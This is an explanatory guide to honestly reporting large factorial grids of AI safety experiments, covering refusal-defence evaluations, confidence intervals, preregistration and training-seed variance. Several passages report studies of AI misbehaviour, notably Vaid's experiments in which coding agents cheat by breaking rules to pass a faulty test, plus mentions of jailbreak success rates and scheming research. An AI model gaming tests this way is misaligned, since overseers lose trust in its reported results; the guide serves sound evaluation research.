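# How to report large factorial grids of AI safety experiments honestly

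## What a grid of safety experiments is, and what can be claimed from one

A factorial grid is an experiment that runs all, or nearly all, combinations of several conditions. In research on the safety of large language models, a typical grid tests a method for making models refuse harmful requests. Researchers try the method on several models, in several languages and on several sets of test requests, and count how often each model gives a harmful answer. Such grids easily produce hundreds of results, but an abstract has room for perhaps four sentences about them. A grid may provide strong evidence for the claim in one of those sentences and almost none for the claim in another, because different claims need different evidence.

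### The parts of a grid

In an invented example, a team builds a defence, a change meant to make a model refuse harmful requests more reliably. The team tests 6 models with the defence and without it (the baseline), in 8 languages and on 5 sets of prompts (a prompt is the text a user sends to the model). Anything the team varies on purpose is a factor, and the values it tries are the levels of that factor. Language is a factor whose levels include Hindi and Zulu, and method is a factor with two levels, defence and baseline. A cell is one combination of levels, with one level from each factor.

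The grid has 6 × 8 × 5 = 240 comparisons. Each comparison has two arms, and each arm is one cell, so there are 480 cells. Each arm gets 200 prompts, with one answer per prompt, for a total of 96,000 answers.

Model, language and method are crossed factors, meaning that every level of one occurs with every level of the others. Prompts are nested within prompt sets, because each set has its own 200 prompts. Penn State's course notes on experimental design give an industrial example of both. Three manufacturers can all use the same three assembly orders, so manufacturer and order are crossed. But each manufacturer has its own two sites, so sites are nested within manufacturers. One firm's "site 1" is unrelated to another's, so there is no general effect of "site 1" to estimate.

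Configurations are nested when they share an underlying model, which matters when counting models. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 model configurations on 315 harmful requests, each in ten languages, with ten answers to each prompt, for a total of 1.9 million answers. The 61 configurations are far from independent, because they come from 16 underlying models in five families, most of them run at several randomness settings.

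Zhang and colleagues asked for ten answers because a model's answers vary at random. A model can refuse a request once and comply with the same request a minute later. A seed is a number that fixes these random choices. A sampling seed controls the answers a model gives, and a training seed controls the random choices made during training. In the invented grid, the team trains each defended model once, with one training seed, and draws one answer per prompt.

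A judge, which may be a rule, a person or another model, then labels each answer safe or unsafe. The failure rate is the share of answers labeled unsafe. When the prompts carry an attack, a technique for getting round a model's refusals, researchers call the share of harmful requests fulfilled the attack success rate. Zhang and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.2, as judge and had two people label 300 of the same answers. They agreed with the judge on safe versus unsafe in 93% to 97% of cases. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of government AI institutes, recommends this kind of check for any automated scoring, though its advice mostly concerns tests of capability.

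### How noisy one comparison is

Suppose a model's true failure rate on one type of prompt is 30%. A sample of 200 such prompts will rarely contain exactly 60 failures. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value that unlimited data would give. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives it as √(p(1−p)/n) for a share p from n independent prompts, which is 3.2 percentage points when p = 0.3 and n = 200.

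A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, here from about 24% to 36%. The 95% refers to the procedure, which produces an interval containing the true value in about 95 of 100 repeats of the experiment. For the difference between two independent arms, the squared standard errors add, so the standard error of the difference is √(3.2² + 3.2²), or about 4.6 points.

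Now suppose the baseline fails on 66 of its 200 prompts (33%) and the defended model on 54 (27%). The defence looks 6 points better, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from 3 points worse to 15 points better. A p-value is the probability, under a stated model, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Under the model that the defence does nothing, the p-value here is 0.19, so a useless defence would produce a gap of 6 points or more, in either direction, in roughly one comparison out of five. This is not the probability that the defence is useless. Many fields call p-values below 0.05 "significant", but the cut-off is a convention. In *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, Wasserstein and Lazar recount the statistician George Cobb's complaint that colleges teach 0.05 because journals use it, and journals use it because colleges taught it.

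The 4.6 points can be too large if both arms answer the same prompts. The team can then compare the arms prompt by prompt, which Miller shows usually shrinks the error because models tend to agree on which prompts are hard. The figure can also be too small, because ordinary confidence intervals leave out the variation due to prompt wording, the randomness setting and the choice of judge, as Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*.

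### Four true sentences from one grid

Suppose the invented grid produced the following results. Each figure is one model's failure rate, averaged over its 40 combinations of language and prompt set.

| Model | Baseline | Defence | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42% | 28% | −14 |
| B | 36% | 25% | −11 |
| C | 33% | 24% | −9 |
| D | 29% | 22% | −7 |
| E | 22% | 19% | −3 |
| F | 18% | 26% | +8 |
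| Mean | 30% | 24% | −6 |

Suppose also that the largest drop in any single comparison is 34 points, and that the worst defended cell, model F in one language on one prompt set, fails on 61% of prompts. An abstract could then contain any of these sentences:

- The defence cuts failure rates by up to 34 points.
- The defence cuts the mean failure rate from 30% to 24%.
- With the defence, every model fails on fewer than 30% of harmful prompts.
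- With the defence, model E is safer than model F.

All four statements are true, but someone who reads only the first will expect a far stronger defence than someone who reads only the second. The third holds for model averages but omits the 61% cell. The fourth omits that F was the safest model until the team applied the defence to it.

Published grids also leave room to choose which result becomes the headline. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) reports three results that could each have been the headline: a mean safety score of 73.2%, a range across models from 52.4% to 86.2%, and no model with top-tier scores in all ten domains tested.

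Even a claim about "most" models can depend on which models are counted. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a test of 14 models in four languages, states in its abstract that most models are modestly less safe on non-English prompts. Its table compares scores on English prompts with scores over all four languages. Seven models, exactly half, score lower over all languages, four score the same and three score higher. Two of the unchanged models have perfect scores only because their providers' filters blocked every prompt before the model could answer. If those two are excluded, seven of 12 models score lower, which is a majority.

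### What each kind of claim needs

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three uses of a sentence about attack success rates: to describe the observed outcomes, to infer something about a wider population, or to evaluate, as in calling one system safer or one method superior. The four sentences above are safe as descriptions of the 96,000 answers, but few readers of an abstract want only a description. They want to know the estimand, which is the exact quantity a claim is about, including the population over which it is averaged. The estimand depends on the kind of claim.

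**Some cell fails.** An existence claim needs one genuine failure, so one cell can prove it. Chouldechova and colleagues note that red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses, often serves as just this sort of "existence proof". *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a single answer in the same way: a response listing slurs counts as a counterexample to a claim, in the published safety report for the model Claude Opus 4.8, that the model does not produce stereotyped outputs. (The report made that claim while discussing one particular bias test, so some of the force depends on reading it generally.)

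To show that some cell fails, the failure has to be real. A judge that wrongly labels 1% of safe answers as unsafe would find 960 "failures" in the invented grid even if no model ever failed, so somebody must read the answer and preferably reproduce it. Showing that a failure exists also doesn't show how often it happens. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on scheming by AI systems with the ape-language studies of the 1970s, in which the chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. That field collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, and tallied the results. "The defence helps in at least one cell" is harder to prove than "some cell fails", because the difference between arms is noisy and the largest of 240 noisy differences tends to overstate the true effect in its cell.

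The claim that **the method helps on average** needs results from all the planned cells and a statement of what the average is over. One cell cannot establish it, since the other 239 comparisons might show the opposite. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a test's fixed questions from accuracy over the wider universe of similar questions. The second has a wider interval because the test's questions are only a sample of that universe.

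In the invented grid the choice changes the conclusion. If all the answers were independent, the 6-point average gain would have a standard error of 4.6/√240, or 0.3 points. They are not independent, because the eight translations of one prompt tend to succeed or fail together. Miller finds that allowing for this on MGSM, a mathematics test with 250 questions in ten languages, raises the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. A larger correction comes from the models. Their changes run from −14 to +8, with a standard deviation of 7.8 points. Treat the six as a sample of models in general and the standard error is 7.8/√6, or 3.2 points, ten times the naive figure; the 95% interval, widened for so small a sample, runs from a gain of 14 points to a loss of 2. So the defence clearly helps these six models on average, and whether it would help the next six is open. (Statisticians call this a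 choice between fixed and random effects for models.)

One failing cell refutes the claim that every cell is safe, but no single clean cell comes close to proving it. To support the claim, the team has to say what failure rate counts as safe and show a low enough upper bound in every cell. With 200 prompts per cell, zero failures still allows a true failure rate of up to 1.5% at 95% confidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the figure for a widely used set of 520 prompts, where a clean result allows up to 0.57%, or one in 174. If all 240 defended cells had a true failure rate of 1%, about 32 of them would show no failures in 200 prompts. Clean results also don't establish that untested cells are safe. *Specification-Based Testing* observes that the expected behaviour on one wording of a request does not establish the same behaviour on another.

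To claim that A ranks above B, the difference between them must be larger than its noise. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) counts the order of two models as resolved only if the interval for their difference excludes zero. The two scores must also measure the same quantity. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which one attack succeeded on 89% of requests and another on 31%, but the first had effectively taken the best of 392 answers per request and the second a single answer. Errors by the judge can also bias a comparison. In their worked example, two systems both truly fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but it makes different mistakes on each, so the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%.

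A ranking of models that is sound on one test may not hold on another. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) ranked 12 models on four tests and found a Kendall's W of 0.10, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no agreement. Some tests had only about 50 items per model, so part of that disagreement is probably sampling noise. Large gaps between models hold up better. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) scored six models under 12 wordings of the judge's instructions, and the safest and least safe models kept their places while models in the middle swapped.

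*Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017) describes a test for the claim that one method beats another on at least u of N datasets. Claims of this kind, which fall between "some" and "all", are often closer to what a grid can support than an average or a universal claim.

### Why safety research meets the problem sharply

An average is less useful for a safety claim than it is in most of machine learning. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that a safety claim concerns the absence of certain failures, so the 0.1% of cases that failed are more informative than a score of 99.9%. Cells of ordinary size often miss such cases. By Kaur's calculation, a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of passing a 520-prompt test without a failure, and reducing that chance to below 5% takes 2,995 prompts. Failures also cluster,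 and *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) finds that three or fewer answers per prompt are unlikely to reveal failures concentrated in a small set of unstable prompts.

Moreover, attackers can choose which cell to target. The mean of 24% in the invented grid gives each language and prompt set equal weight, which might roughly suit a population of ordinary users, but someone who wants a harmful answer and knows about the 61% cell will use that one. They can also try repeatedly. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a request with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 0.98 probability of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Not every attacker knows the weakest cell, but published tables make it easier to find.

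The hardest problem to fix is that models are few and unlike one another, whereas a medical trial can recruit more patients. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a joint testing exercise, covered ten languages and five categories of harm but only two models. When more models are tested, an effect often runs in different directions for different models. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) found that localized versions of harmful requests lowered attack success for five of seven leading open models on one test and raised it for the other two. Zhang and colleagues expected models to be least safe in languages with little training data, yet 22 of their 61 configurations failed most often in English, including all 16 from the Grok family. On a second dataset, 22 of 53 configurations failed most often in English, but eight of these were from Grok and eight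 from GPT, which had none among the first 22.

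## Fixing the questions, conditions and analysis before the runs

The invented team could write four true headlines because it chose among them after seeing the results. The simplest protection is to write the headline first and leave the numbers blank. Researchers preregister a study by putting that headline, the design and the analysis in a dated public record before they see the data. Clinical trials have had a public registry in the United States since 2000. Psychologists took up the practice amid a replication crisis. A 2015 project repeated published psychology studies and found significant results in 36% of the repeats, compared with 97% of the originals. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) argues that preregistration is even more necessary for experiments on AI, because another run costs cents and readers of the paper can't tell it happened.

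### The plan, in order

For the invented grid, a plan could go like this:

1. Write the claim with blanks: "Across these six models, the defence changes the mean failure rate by __ points (95% interval __ to __)." A sentence like "the defence works" is no use here, because no result could contradict it.
2. Name the estimand. Here it is the mean change over six models, eight languages and five prompt sets, all weighted equally, with one answer per prompt and a stated judge. Settle what counts as one independent observation too. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, describes a student who simulates a million network packets in a single run and takes n to be a million, when the experiment has one unit observed a million times. In the grid, the eight translations of a prompt form one unit.
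3. Choose one primary contrast, here defended minus baseline on the failure rate.
4. List the levels of every factor, with a reason for each.
5. Label every other comparison. Secondary comparisons, such as the effect in each language, are planned and the team reports them however they turn out. Everything else is exploratory and supplies hypotheses for a later study.
6. Decide what to do with crashed runs, empty answers and answers the judge cannot label.
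7. Freeze the exact prompts, model versions, settings, judge instructions and analysis scripts, and disclose the pilot runs. Vaccaro's template asks how many prompt wordings the team tried. Trying fifteen is legitimate, but the winner may have won because it gave the expected result. Running the scripts on made-up data first exposes many of the gaps in a plan.

The way invalid answers are scored can change a study's main result. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) compared seven commercial models with a crude rule that calls a scene unsafe if its image file is large. The rule was right on 82.3% of 1,200 cases. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 79.2% with its 41 invalid responses counted as wrong. Without them it scores about 82% and ties with the rule. Either treatment is defensible if researchers choose it before seeing both scores.

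In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) wrote down beforehand how they would handle invalid outputs. They would rerun each one once with the same settings, drop it if it failed again, and discard any model with more than half its outputs invalid. Dropping answers is riskier in a safety grid, where a provider's filter may block the most harmful prompts. The plan should give blocked prompts their own category, and the paper should report how many there were in each arm.

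### Choosing levels when the models are a convenience sample

Researchers mostly test the models they can access and afford. No formula can make those models a random sample, so the 3.2-point standard error from treating the six models as a sample is at best a rough guide to results on six others. Researchers can honestly limit the claim to the six models by name, or they can write an eligibility rule and test every model that meets it or a random sample of those models. Thomas and colleagues included mid-tier conversational models from four named providers, available through one public service, and excluded small and special-purpose variants. They recommend a rule precise enough for an outsider to decide whether a new release qualifies.

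When the budget allows only a few models, testing six from six families gives better evidence about models in general than testing six from two families. Models from the same family tend to behave alike, as the Grok configurations did in Zhang and colleagues' grid.

Prompts are easier to sample properly. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, began with 103 programming problems, found 86 whose tests had a suitable form, and drew 20 of them with a recorded seed. Languages usually have to be chosen deliberately, and the list should include some where the team expects the defence to fail. Krishnamachari advises committing to all such conditions before looking at results and then reporting every one, including those where the method does not help. Vaccaro makes the same point about models, arguing that results from three models are stronger evidence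 when the team committed to three in advance than when it tested six and reported only the three that worked.

A full grid may cost too much, so teams usually fix default settings and vary one factor at a time. This cannot reveal interactions. If a defence fails only for model F in Zulu, a team that varies language on model A and then varies models in English will never see the failure. Krishnamachari's alternative is a fractional factorial design, which runs a structured subset of the cells and can still estimate the main effects and selected interactions.

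### Dividing a fixed budget

Miller gives a formula for the smallest difference between two arms that a test is likely to detect. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, it is

δ = 2.8 × √((ω² + (σ_A² + σ_B²)/K) / n)

Here n is the number of independent prompts and K the number of answers per prompt in each arm. The term ω² is the variance, from prompt to prompt, of the true difference between the arms. The terms σ_A² and σ_B² are the random variation in each arm's answers to the same prompt. Only this random variation shrinks when K rises. With Miller's illustrative values (ω² = 1/9 and 1/6 for each σ²), the formula gives:

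| Design | Answers per arm | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 200 prompts, 1 answer each | 200 | 13.2 points |
| 200 prompts, 10 answers each | 2,000 | 7.5 points |
| 2,000 prompts, 1 answer each | 2,000 | 4.2 points |

For the same number of answers, new prompts give more precise estimates than repeated ones, but someone has to write, check and translate each new prompt, while a repeat needs only computing time. If preparing a prompt costs c times as much as getting one more answer from both arms, the most efficient K is √(c(σ_A² + σ_B²)/ω²), a standard result for two-stage sampling. With Miller's values, K is about 2 when c is 1, and 6 when c is 12. A pilot can supply more realistic variances.

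More prompts or answers per model add little precision to a claim about models in general. In the invented grid, almost all of the spread in the six models' changes is real variation between them, so doubling the prompts in every cell would leave the standard error at 3.2 points. Spending the same 96,000 answers on 12 models, with 100 prompts per cell, would cut it to about 2.3 if the new models vary as much as the first six. Having an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point average gain would require about 16 models. Training seeds matter for the same reason when a defence involves training, because more answers from one trained copy don't show how a second training run would turn out.

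### Showing that a difference is too small to matter

Safety researchers sometimes claim that nothing important changed, for instance that a defence does not make a model refuse more harmless requests. An ordinary significance test cannot support such a claim, because a small study will usually find no significant difference whether or not one exists. An equivalence test, usually done as two one-sided tests, can support it.

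The team first sets a margin Δ, the largest difference it would call negligible, and gives a reason for it. Suppose the margin is 2 percentage points because the company deploying the model has said it would tolerate that many extra refusals. The team then tests the hypothesis that the true difference is −2 points or lower and the hypothesis that it is +2 points or higher. For an observed difference d with standard error SE, it calculates (d + Δ)/SE and (Δ − d)/SE. If both exceed 1.645, the team rejects both hypotheses at the 5% level and may call the arms equivalent within 2 points. This is the same as checking that the entire 90% confidence interval lies between −2 and +2. Krishnamachari uses the 95% interval, which is stricter.

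Two invented results show how far this can part from an ordinary test:

| Prompts per arm | Harmless requests refused | Difference (SE) | p-value for no difference | 90% interval | Equivalent within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 10.0% baseline, 10.8% defended | 0.8 (0.3) | 0.009 | 0.3 to 1.3 | Yes |
| 200 | 10% baseline, 11% defended | 1.0 (3.1) | 0.74 | −4.0 to 6.0 | Not shown |

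In the large study, the defence almost certainly increases refusals, but by an amount the company has already said it would accept. The two test statistics are 9.2 and 3.9. In the small study they are 1.0 and 0.3, and the data are as consistent with an increase of 6 points as with a decrease of 4. A paper that reported "no significant effect on harmless requests" from the small study would be accurate, but most readers would take it to mean that the defence has no effect, which the data do not show.

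Showing equivalence requires planning because it takes many prompts. If the true difference is zero and about 10% of harmless requests are refused, an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 2 percentage points requires roughly 3,900 independent prompts per arm. Researchers also need to set the margin before they see the data, because afterward they can always choose one wide enough to contain the confidence interval.

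Often only one direction matters, so a single test against one side of the margin is enough. Xu and Chen (2026) used such non-inferiority tests in *What Does a Harness Repair?* to study harnesses, which are the prompts, token limits and parsing rules around a model. In 7 of 9 test cells with small models, switching off the model's written reasoning was not meaningfully worse than a more elaborate repair.

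### Two recent safety studies that planned first

Barrios and Barrios audited six benchmarks that test whether multimodal models, which take images as well as text, can tell if a situation is safe. On one, a rule based on image size matched or beat six of the seven commercial models, so a model can score well there without understanding the scene. Most of the audit compares how well 14 open models rank dangerous scenes with how well they label them.

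Before each analysis, Barrios and Barrios wrote down the question, data, metrics and decision rule, usually with explicit predictions, and froze the scripts. The paper then lists 30 predictions that failed. They had expected every pair of judge models to agree on at least 85% of answers, but GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 agreed on 77%. They had also expected the average of two small models to rank scenes better than one larger model, but it did slightly worse. They concede that one failed check was ill-posed. Such a list is rare, and it is useful because readers can see which results surprised the researchers. However, these predictions are weaker evidence than predictions about data not yet collected, because some of the analyses were probably new calculations on existing model scores.

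Vaid studied whether cheating spreads among AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which it could pass only by breaking a rule in its instructions. Vaid found that 7% of the agents working alone cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

Before each of the 17 experiments, Vaid committed a protocol to the project's repository that fixed the sample size, primary outcome, contrasts, analysis code and a predicted range for each hypothesis. Vaid chose the sample sizes using simulations based on rates from earlier experiments, and most experiments had 84 agents per condition (six runs on each of 14 problems). Failed sessions do not count towards the total, and each protocol amendment has a date and a reason. Vaid treats the tests within each experiment as confirmatory and keeps them separate from a pooled analysis that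 was planned only after the experiments.

This is careful work, but two things limit what the label "preregistered" adds. First, the protocols will become public only when the article is published, so readers have to take the dates on trust until then. Second, the design is narrower than "20,111 agents from six frontier models" suggests. One model, gpt-5.6-luna, supplied 16,129 of the agents, and the choice of model matters a great deal. When shown an accepted cheat, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never cheated. The total also counts an agent that worked for several rounds once per round. The largest experiment had 9,167 agents but only 12 networks, and Vaid notes that it had little power to detect whether the shape of a network matters.

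### Exploration, retired models and changed plans

Preregistration suits confirmation better than exploration, and some safety work is rightly exploratory. A red team looking for one failure needs no registered hypothesis, because the failure is real however many prompts it took to find. For claims about averages and comparisons, researchers can explore first, then confirm on fresh runs. In Vaid's second experiment, a surprising 33% of agents in teams cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. The third experiment traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases with that sentence, and agents in teams without it cheated in 4 of 68. Researchers with a single grid can explore on some of the prompts and hold back the rest for the registered analysis.

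Some researchers doubt that a plan helps when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, an objection Vaccaro takes from the economist John Horton and colleagues. Vaccaro replies that the low cost and speed are the problem, because they let a team search many set-ups and report only one. But a dishonest or forgetful team can still run the whole grid first and register the plan afterwards, and the template's question about pilot runs will reveal this only if the team answers honestly.

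Thomas and colleagues close this loophole by committing to run the study on the next eligible model released. They tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. When a set-up had produced a false finding on one model, the false finding disappeared on the next model in 17 of 23 cases on one task and 32 of 44 on the other. Some of the false findings were probably noise that any fresh data would have removed, because each task had 100 items and a result only 3 points from the truth counted as false. The wait for the next model is short, with a median of about ten days.

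A plan can allow for models being retired mid-study. It should require the team to record exact model versions and access dates and to keep every input and output, and it should specify whether a retired model will be replaced and by what rule. Krishnamachari recommends running both arms together within each block, in random order, so that any changes over time affect both. If a team finishes all the baselines in March and starts the defended runs in May, it may mistake the effect of a provider's unannounced update for the effect of the defense.

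Deviations from the plan are common even in careful studies, and they do little harm if readers can see them. A useful log gives the date of each change, the reason, whether anyone had seen results by then, and the outcome under the original plan where it can still be computed. Xu and Chen set a strict standard. They froze the design of each of their four studies at a recorded time and registered the fourth publicly. Because they failed to commit a set of digital fingerprints before the fourth study's first replication run, they report all of that study's results as descriptive. They also cite nine other AI studies with frozen designs or similar safeguards.

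## How much one cell varies with prompts, sampled answers and training seeds

Suppose the invented team repeats one cell of its grid, in which a defended model failed on 54 of 200 prompts (27%). The new result will differ by an amount that depends on what the team repeats. It could sample new answers to the same prompts, write 200 new prompts of the same kind, or train the model again. Language models are trained in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a very large body of text. In post-training, which is much shorter, it learns to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A defence that involves training usually belongs to post-training, so the team could repeat that stage with a new seed. With far more money, it could also repeat pretraining.

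| What the team repeats | What changes | Claims for which the change is noise |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The answers | How often a model fails |
| Choice of prompts | The requests and their wording | How a model handles a type of request |
| Post-training | The defended copy of the model | Whether a defence works |
| Pretraining | The base model underneath | Whether some pretraining data makes models safer |

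A company testing the one model it is about to release can ignore the last two rows, because the random effects of training are already fixed in that model. A paper about a defence has to account for variation from post-training, because another lab that follows the same procedure will end up with a different model.

### Prompts and sampled answers

Miller's split of the noise between prompts and answers also applies to the mean score of a single arm:

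variance of the mean = (V + S/K) / n

As before, there are n prompts with K answers each. V is the variance between prompts in the true probability of failure, and S is the average variance of the answers to a single prompt. If failure probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, V is 1/12 and S is 1/6. Compared with one answer per prompt, two answers cut the variance of the cell's estimated failure rate by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds. The team has to average the K answers into one score per prompt before it calculates anything else.

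A team can remove the answer noise by setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most likely next word. Miller advises against this unless the team wants to study the model at that temperature. With one-word answers and failure probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, temperature zero turns every prompt's failure probability into 0 or 1, which raises V from 1/12 to 1/4. A single answer per prompt at the ordinary temperature has the same total variance, so temperature zero doesn't reduce it, and sampling more answers per prompt can no longer reduce it either. The failure rate can also shift, because a request that the model would fulfil 40% of the time at the ordinary temperature counts as safe at temperature zero.

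### Prompts that come in groups

This formula assumes independent prompts. Translations of one request are not independent, and neither are variants of one attack. For scores that come in groups, or clusters, Miller gives a clustered standard error:

SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) )

SE is the ordinary standard error, s_ic is score i in group c, and s̄ is the overall mean. The sum runs over all pairs of different scores within a group. The products are positive when scores in a group tend to fall on the same side of the mean, which increases the error, and they roughly cancel when the scores are unrelated. The correction tripled the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but only raised it from 0.46 to 0.51 points on RACE-H, another reading test, so a team can't guess the correction in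 advance.

For groups of equal size m, survey statisticians divide the sample size by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, to estimate the equivalent number of independent observations. Here ρ is the share of the variance that lies between groups. In the invented grid, each prompt appears in eight languages, so m is 8. If ρ were 0.5, the design effect would be 4.5, and the 8,000 answers from one model in one arm would be equivalent to about 1,800 independent ones.

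Scores vary especially widely on tests that build many prompts from a few templates. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) drew sets of 100 problems from a mathematics test of this kind. The standard deviation of the score across sets was 2.7 points when each problem came from its own template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten variants each. The ordinary 95% interval was equally wide in both cases, so with ten templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

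The correction is also less reliable with few groups, because ten templates give little information about how much templates differ. Qiu tried resampling whole templates, a method related to the clustered standard error, and the resulting intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. On a coding test whose 40 tasks all came from one repository, the intervals never contained the true score. Qiu's remedy is to estimate ρ from earlier results on the same test, or from a pilot with at least 15 sources, and multiply the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage to between 93% and 98%. It did not work for a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds, where coverage fell as low as 76%. Attack studies that count the best of many attempts will probably have the same problem.

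### Two arms on the same prompts

To compare the arms prompt by prompt, the team takes the difference d between them on each prompt. Miller's paired standard error is the ordinary formula applied to those differences:

SE_paired = √( Σ(d_i − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) )

If the team has only the summary figures, it can calculate the standard error of the paired difference between two arms as √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r·SE_A·SE_B), where SE_A and SE_B are the arms' standard errors and r is the correlation between their scores across prompts.

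In the comparison from the first section, the baseline failed on 66 of 200 prompts and the defended model on 54. Suppose both failed on the same 42 prompts, the baseline alone on 24 and the defended model alone on 12. The correlation is then 0.58, and accounting for it reduces the standard error of the 6-point difference from 4.6 to 3.0 points. Without any new data, the 95% interval, which ran from 3 points worse to 15 points better, now runs from 0.2 to 11.8 points better.

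If the prompts also come in groups, the team adds up the deviations d − d̄ within each group, squares each group's total, sums the squares, takes the square root and divides by n.

### Small test sets and cells with few failures

All these intervals extend 1.96 standard errors either side of an estimate, which assumes that the estimate follows a normal distribution. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies this assumption for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated data with known true rates. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so less often. The bootstrap, which resamples the data many times and uses the spread of the results, was no better.

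The problem is worse in safety grids than this average suggests, because so many of their cells have rates near zero. A cell with no failures has an estimated standard error of zero, so its interval runs from 0% to 0%. If a model fails on 1% of prompts, 13% of samples of 200 prompts will contain no failures, and the intervals from those samples will all exclude the true rate.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927:

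( p + z²/2n ± z·√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

It differs most from the normal interval where failures are rare:

| Failures | Normal interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 200 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.9% |
| 3 of 200 | −0.2% to 3.2% | 0.5% to 4.3% |
| 60 of 200 | 24% to 36% | 24% to 37% |
| 1 of 20 | −5% to 15% | 1% to 24% |

(The 1.5% limit quoted earlier for a clean cell of 200 is a one-sided bound, so the whole 5% risk of error is at the upper end.) The middle 95% of a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + failures and 1 + non-failures is an equally good interval and just as easy to compute. This Bayesian interval starts from the assumption that every rate is equally likely. For grouped questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that only a Bayesian model of the groups gave the right coverage in small samples.

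In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) ran a wider set of simulations for tests of 15 to 100 items and built the results into a free package, evalstats. For yes-or-no scores, the package uses the Wilson interval for a single rate and the Bonett–Price interval for a paired difference. The Bonett–Price interval adds one to each count of prompts on which only one arm failed and two to the number of prompts, then applies the usual normal formula. For a p-value, Arawjo recommends the mid-p version of McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts on which the arms disagree and calculates how often a fair coin would split them so unevenly. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items, and evalstats gives no statistics below 15.

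The two papers differ on paired yes-or-no scores. Bowyer and colleagues recommend their own Bayesian method, but in Arawjo's simulations Bonett–Price had better coverage in the worst cases and fewer false positives. Since it also needs only arithmetic, Bonett–Price seems the better default. At 200 prompts the choice hardly matters. For the 24 and 12 prompts above, Bonett–Price gives an interval from 0.0 to 11.9 points. McNemar's mid-p value is 0.047, compared with 0.19 when the team ignored the pairing.

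So far the defence appears to help, but only just. None of these methods accounts for random variation in training, however. The evalstats package offers intervals for repeated runs, but Arawjo leaves their validation to later work.

### What a second training run can change

Suppose that training the defended model again with a new seed typically moves its true failure rate by 3 points. Suppose also that the model fails on 27% of 440 prompts, so that the choice of prompts contributes a standard error of 2.1 points. Independent errors add as squares, and the team can compare ways of spending more money:

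| Design | Total standard error |
|---|---|
| One training run, 440 prompts | √(3² + 2.1²) = 3.7 points |
| One training run, 4,400 prompts | √(3² + 0.7²) = 3.1 points |
| Five training runs, the same 440 prompts | √(3²/5 + 2.1²) = 2.5 points |

Using ten times as many prompts cannot bring the error below 3 points. Five runs on the same prompts bring it down to 2.5 points. That estimate is slightly too high, because each run also samples new answers, so averaging the runs removes some of the answer noise.

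Pairing doesn't remove this error either. Combining a run-to-run spread of 3 points with the paired standard error of 3.0 gives the 6-point improvement a standard error of 4.2 and an interval from 2 points worse to 14 points better. This copy of the defended model still probably fails less often than the baseline on such prompts, but the data don't show that another copy would.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how large this spread can be. They set out to study the known problem that fine-tuning a model (training it further on a smaller dataset) can weaken its refusals even when the data is harmless. They found that they first needed to know how repeatable a safety score was.

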